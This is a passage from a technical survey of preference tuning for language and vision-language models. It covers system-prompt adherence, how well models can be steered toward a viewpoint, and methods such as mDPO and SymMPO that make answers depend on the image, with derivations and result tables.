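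The recognition training has the first structure. Each question appears with descriptions of both sides, and the correct answer reverses with the description, so a model that always favours one side gets half the examples wrong. The original training had the second structure. Its pairs contained no instructions, so they did not reward one answer under *every* instruction, but nothing in them discouraged the preference from spreading. The DPO result at $\beta=2$ shows that a strong KL penalty can limit the spread.

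Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide a more practical test, using preference pairs designed to make models obey their system prompts. About 10,000 pairs came from realistic assistants, such as one that writes only sales emails or one that plays a duck and may only quack. Some user messages tried to draw the assistant away from its instructions. The preferred response came from GPT-4o, and the rejected one from a smaller model that broke the instructions more often. In another 10,000 pairs, the rejected response answered the same user message but followed a different system prompt. In the last 10,000, the preferred response met the user's constraints, and the rejected one was written for a looser version of the request.

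They first gave four base models SFT on good examples of system-prompt use, then applied DPO. The table shows the percentage of tests passed before and after DPO:

| Model | Realistic assistants | Distracting conversations | Formatting rules | Rules under pressure | Guarding an access code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 → 64.9 | 24.6 → 66.7 | 59.4 → 77.9 | 72.9 → 72.7 | 73.1 → 77.1 |
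| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6 → 56.5 | 26.6 → 52.2 | 39.8 → 69.1 | 64.9 → 67.1 | 64.8 → 74.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.0 → 45.6 | 26.4 → 49.0 | 44.5 → 64.9 | 76.9 → 69.5 | 64.1 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.7 → 56.9 | 31.5 → 74.0 | 53.8 → 68.7 | 64.0 → 63.4 | 63.9 → 54.9 |

All four models improved greatly on the first three tests, as expected, since the training pairs reward following the system prompt. Results were mixed on the other two tests, which contain many attempts to make the model break its rules. Training on one kind of instruction evidently does not improve obedience to every kind. OLMo improved from 60% to 81% at doing what the simpler rules required, but fell from 93% to 60% at withholding what they forbade. Qwen changed in the same way.

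A model could also satisfy many of the pairs in the first group by learning to write more like GPT-4o, regardless of the system prompt. Mu and colleagues did not train on each group separately, so it is unclear how much the pairs with swapped system prompts contributed. They also did not measure variety.

Applying classifier-free guidance to the system prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score in distracting conversations from 61.9% to 78.8%. After SFT and DPO, the same model scored 81.0% without guidance and 83.9% with it. Tuning seems to have already provided most of the improvement that guidance could add on this test.

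The persona results of Liu and colleagues fit this account more loosely. General preference data contain many prompts with instructions, and people usually prefer responses that follow them. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher steerability to better instruction following. The few stances that became harder to elicit could be ones that the training data discouraged under any prompt. But Liu and colleagues did not vary the preference pairs, so their results are consistent with this explanation and do not test it.

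A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions, varying only the share of preference pairs in which the preferred side reverses with the instruction. If the account is right, steerability should rise with that share, even when the models' default answers are equally one-sided.

### Learning a perspective from examples

A prompt can also convey a perspective through examples. Given several of one person's survey answers, a model can try to predict the next. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this *in-context steerability*. The model must infer how the person answers rather than recall a fact it already knows.

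They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a large collection of such tasks. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for. On eight tests of ordinary knowledge and skills, where examples only show the model what to do, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

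The persona study used a different task and baseline, which may explain why these results seem to contradict it. Liu and colleagues stated the desired view outright and compared preference-tuned models with SFT models. Sorensen and colleagues left the model to infer the view and compared finished models with pretrained ones. The finished models had gone through several kinds of tuning, so the decline cannot be attributed to preference tuning alone.

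Sorensen and colleagues also developed a remedy, called Spectrum Tuning. It starts from the pretrained model and uses supervised learning on sequences that contain a task description and many outputs from the same source. The source may be one person's opinions, a collection of poems or draws from a random distribution. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. These are average results on tasks from data sources left out of training:

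| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on multiple choice (relative) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on multiple choice (relative) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Distance from the target distribution of answers | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid outputs per 100, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

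The prediction loss is high when a model gives the person's actual answer a low probability. The instruction-tuned models had more than twice the loss of the pretrained models, although average accuracy on these tasks was almost the same. Much of the difference must therefore come from overconfidence. A model that gives its first choice a probability of 99% has a high loss whenever a person answers differently, even if it uses the examples as well as it did before instruction tuning. The lower accuracy on many tasks in the full collection is better evidence that the instruction-tuned models adapt less. Measuring the effect of the examples themselves would require testing the same models with and without them.

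*SimBench* (2025) found a related pattern across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that predicted how groups of people would answer questions. Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and base models did better on the most divisive questions. A narrow distribution fits people's answers less well the more they disagree.

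Spectrum Tuning raised variety while matching or slightly improving the pretrained models' ability to adapt, so a model need not lose variety to respond to the prompt. Sorensen and colleagues also applied it to the instruction-tuned models. Their relative prediction loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, and the number of distinct valid outputs from a description rose from 11.7 to 33.4.

It is less clear that the content of the training data explains the improved adaptation. A controlled comparison used the same format and number of examples but replaced the varied tasks with ones that test knowledge and skills. The resulting models produced 12.7 distinct valid outputs from a description, compared with 21.8 for the models trained on varied tasks, and matched target distributions less well. But their prediction loss on the multiple-choice tasks was the same. The kind of data clearly affected variety,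 but practice at learning from a sequence of examples may have been enough to preserve steerability.

### Choosing the mix of views

Recognition training restored access to the other side but left the default one-sided. Dierking and colleagues address the default with *stance-distribution matching*. The developer chooses a target $q$, which specifies how often each perspective should appear on questions where people reasonably differ. Training then adds a third term to the usual objective:

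$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $p_\pi$ gives the share of each perspective in the model's answers and $\lambda$ is the weight on matching the target. If $p_0$ gives the shares at the ordinary optimum, the new optimum has

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

Only each perspective's share of the total probability changes. Among answers that express the same perspective, the relative probabilities stay as they were at the ordinary optimum, so the model still favours the best-rewarded answers within each perspective.

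The effect can be large. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two sides, and every answer on the first side has a reward 0.3 higher than every answer on the second. At $\beta=0.01$, the ordinary optimum favours the first side by about ten trillion to one. With an even target and $\lambda=1$, that side's share is 57%. Dierking and colleagues used these values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

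A judge model rates the stance of each sampled answer on the seven-point scale, and the method compares the ratings with the target. The method pools ratings from all relevant prompts because measuring the shares separately for every prompt would take too many samples. As a result, a model can meet an even target without varying its stance on any single question, by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest.

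Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two runs, each of which rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share of default answers rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run made less progress toward its target partly because many of its questions involved both dimensions, so the reward worked against the target. Neither run tested whether the model could still take a particular side when instructed. The target applies only to default answers, so a model could meet it without responding to such instructions.

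## Vision-language models that learn to ignore the picture

Vision-language models take a picture and a question as their condition and write an answer. They often hallucinate, meaning they describe things the picture does not show. Developers try to reduce this by applying DPO to pairs of answers. But as with the one-sided training in the previous section, a model can learn to prefer the right answer in each pair without using the picture that makes it right.

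### Preference tuning with the pictures removed

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tuned Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs. One run used ordinary DPO, and another used the same questions and answers without the pictures. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers to questions about pictures from 0 to 6, ordinary DPO raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28. The model tuned without pictures did about as well, or slightly better.

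This evidence is modest because the gain from ordinary DPO was small and the benchmark has only 96 pictures. It suggests that the pictures added little to what the model learned from the preference pairs, but not that the tuned model ignores pictures when answering. Testing that would require asking the same question about different pictures and measuring how much the answers change. Wang and colleagues do give examples of the DPO-tuned model accepting a false description in the question or guessing without regard to the picture.

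Some of this neglect may come from earlier training. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, measured the probability a vision-language model assigned to 1,000 captions before they tuned it. The probability was highest with no picture, lower with a picture that contradicted the caption, and lowest with the matching picture. Other differences between the pictures could affect these scores. A stricter test would use two pictures and a caption for each, and check whether swapping the pictures reverses which caption is more likely.

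### How the picture drops out of the loss

With a picture $m$ and a question $q$ as the condition, the DPO loss given earlier becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right).$$

The picture appears in all four probabilities, but it is the same picture each time. Suppose tuning brings the model to the KL-regularised optimum for a reward $u(q,y)$ that does not depend on the picture. Substituting that optimum into the loss cancels both the normalising term $Z(m,q)$ and the reference probabilities, leaving

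$$-\log\sigma\big(u(q,y_w)-u(q,y_l)\big).$$

Here $u$ does not depend on the picture, just as a prompt-independent reward does not depend on the prompt. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or more careful, the model can lower the loss by favouring such answers for every picture.

A small change per token can greatly reduce the loss. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Wang and colleagues used, raising the log-odds of the preferred answer by 30 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.05. In a 100-token answer, that increase averages 0.3 per token.

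A model can lower the ordinary loss without using the picture only if the text reveals which answer is preferred. If half the pictures shown with the question "Is there a dog?" contain a dog, always preferring "yes" is wrong half the time, and the model has to use the picture to do better. Whether a model trained with this loss learns to ignore the picture therefore depends on the preference pairs.

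### One answer, two pictures

The remedy in *mDPO* keeps the ordinary loss and adds two terms. The first compares the same answer under two pictures:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

Here $m_w$ is the original picture and $m_l$ is a random crop of it that lacks some of the information. The answer is the same on both sides, so its style alone cannot lower this term. If tuning multiplies the answer's probability by the same factor with both pictures, the term stays at 0.69. It falls only if the factor is larger with the original picture than with the crop.

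That could still happen while the answer becomes less likely with both pictures, as long as it loses more with the crop. The second term, called an anchor, discourages this:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\delta\right).$$

With $\delta=0$, the setting in the main experiments, it pushes the preferred answer's probability above its level in the reference model.

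These are the results for Bunny and a larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The middle two columns give the share of descriptions that contain hallucinations, and the last gives the share of a picture's objects that the descriptions mention.

| Model | MMHalBench score | Hallucinations, Object HalBench | Hallucinations, AMBER | Objects mentioned, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
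| With DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| With mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| With mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Hallucinations fell sharply in both models. Bunny also mentioned a smaller share of the objects in the images, so part of its improvement may come from describing less. LLaVA mentioned a slightly larger share than before tuning, so describing less does not explain its improvement.

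For Bunny, about half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHalBench came from one of the eight categories, questions that make a false claim about the picture. Bunny scored 0.83 on these questions before tuning, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. This is the best evidence in the study that the answers came to depend more on the picture, since the text of these questions suggests a wrong answer.

The two added terms worked best together, with an MMHalBench score of 2.96, compared with 2.50 for the picture comparison alone and 2.36 for the anchor alone. Using an unrelated picture instead of a crop as the second picture raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.7%, probably because unrelated pictures are too easy to tell apart from the original.

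### Whether the loss or the data is at fault

Wu and colleagues object that a model trained with cropped pictures can learn to lower the answer's probability whenever a picture looks cropped, whether or not the answer fits the picture. They built a dataset of more than 11,000 pairs of pictures that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position, with a matching answer for each picture.

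The S-VCO loss raises an answer's probability with the matching picture and lowers it with the contradicting one, both relative to its probability with no picture. It then does the same for the other answer, with the pictures' roles reversed. Each picture matches one answer and contradicts the other, so recognising which picture was edited doesn't help the model.

They trained two models with each method and averaged the percentage change over nine measures:

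| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-Next-Interleave 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, general preference data | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO, general preference data | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO, contrasting pictures | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO, contrasting pictures | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, contrasting pictures | +12.2% | +8.6% |

On general data, mDPO did better than DPO, as Wang and colleagues found. On the new data, DPO did as well as mDPO or better, even though it never compares two pictures. The two answers in each new pair differ mainly in a detail that can be checked against the picture, so learning to prefer one style helps less. Much of the original problem therefore seems to lie in the data. S-VCO's further gain suggests that the loss matters too, but over half of its average gain on the second model comes from two measures on the small MMHalBench test.

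*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) also changes the answers rather than the pictures. It pairs the good answer with an extra rejected answer, which the model generates from the question without the picture.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that mDPO wrongly omits the term $\beta\log Z(m,q)$ in DPO's reward. The term cancels when two answers are compared for the same picture, but not when the same answer is compared across two pictures. Without it, the loss no longer corresponds exactly to the reward model it started from. By their own calculation, though, the omission changes only the size of each update, not its direction, so the loss still makes the answer depend more on the picture.

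Their alternative, SymMPO, takes two similar pictures and the preferred answer for each. The model learns to prefer the first answer when shown the first picture and the second answer when shown the second. This is the two-pair loss from the previous section with pictures in place of instructions, and every $Z$ cancels.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 questions and pictures:

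| Training | Hallucinations, Object-HalBench | MMHal-Bench score | Yes/no accuracy, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 56.5% | 2.26 | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 2.44 | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 2.71 | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 2.89 | 82.6% |

Ordinary DPO had the fewest hallucinations in open descriptions, and the larger 13B model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about fine details in the training data hurt mDPO and SymMPO on this test. But only those two methods improved accuracy on yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. A model can hallucinate less by writing more cautiously, but it usually needs the picture to answer such questions correctly. These results suggest that DPO mainly changed how the model described pictures, while mDPO and SymMPO made its answers depend more on what the pictures show.

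None of these three studies measured output entropy. They give evidence that wanted sensitivity increased, but do not show whether a model's answers to the same picture and question became more or less varied.

### Changes in the picture that should not matter

Varying the input during training can also reduce a model's sensitivity to it, if the preferred answer stays the same. *RemoteShield* (2026) trains a model for satellite pictures on clean and disturbed versions of the same input, with the same preferred and rejected answers for both. This rewards the model for keeping the same preference when the disturbance should make no difference.

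Tuning a model to distrust misleading pictures does not by itself stop the order of the evidence from affecting which evidence it follows. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) presents evidence both as text and as a picture of text. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever came second, favouring the text by about 69 percentage points when the text was second and the picture by about 68 when the picture was second. DPO on 1,834 pairs with misleading pictures made the model follow such pictures less often overall. However, it only slightly reduced the preference for the picture when the picture came second, and it strengthened the preference for text when the text came second.

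### The same idea for written instructions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, apply the idea to prompts that contain several constraints. They take two instructions, $c$ and $c'$, that differ in some constraints, with matching answers A and B. The model learns to prefer the two correct pairings to the two swapped ones. If $L$ is the log-odds of A against B, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in their loss simplifies to

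$$\beta\Big(\big[L(c)-L(c')\big]-\big[L_{\text{ref}}(c)-L_{\text{ref}}(c')\big]\Big).$$

This is $\beta$ times the amount by which tuning has increased the instruction's effect on the log-odds. The loss therefore directly trains wanted sensitivity, and any reward that favours one answer under both instructions cancels out.

It does not guarantee the right answer each time. If tuning raises the log-odds of A by 10 under $c$ and by 5 under $c'$, the loss falls even though A has become more likely under both. SymMPO's separate comparisons would penalise the increase under $c'$. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement over DPO of 2.18% on their own test and 2.83% on three others.

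### One image, two prompts

For image generators, the prompt is the condition and the image is the output. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make an image more likely under its true caption than under an altered one. A language model writes the altered caption, for example by changing "inside" to "outside".

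The loss has the same form as mDPO's picture comparison, but Xian and colleagues derive it by applying the reward and penalty to the probability of a caption given an image. The normalising term then depends only on the shared image, so it cancels. The same reasoning would justify mDPO's comparison if one treated the answer as the input and the picture as the output.

On one set of test prompts, the tuned model's images had higher CLIP scores than those of the original model 57% of the time, compared with 54% for DPO on pairs of images and 52% for supervised tuning alone. Xian and colleagues also measured how much better the model predicts an image with the true caption than with the altered one, which is close to a minimal-pair test. Their models had some of the highest scores.

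Changes of position were less useful than Flow-GRPO's success with them might suggest. Leaving them out of training gave mixed results, and one version of the method improved. Xian and colleagues suggest that "left" and "right" are often ambiguous in captions because the viewpoint is unclear.

*CPO* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for image models that follow a visual guide such as a human pose. Two generated images that differ in pose usually also differ in colour, background and flaws, and DPO learns from all these differences. In one example from the paper, the image with the better pose had a strange round mark on a motorcycle. CPO instead keeps one real photograph and compares its true pose with a slightly wrong one.

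Pose accuracy rose from 72.5 to 88.0, close to the 92.5 that the pose detector scores on real photographs. At equal pose accuracy, CPO had a better FID than DPO, so its images were closer overall to real ones. FID combines image quality with variety across many conditions, so the better score could come from cleaner images even if the images for a single pose had become more alike.
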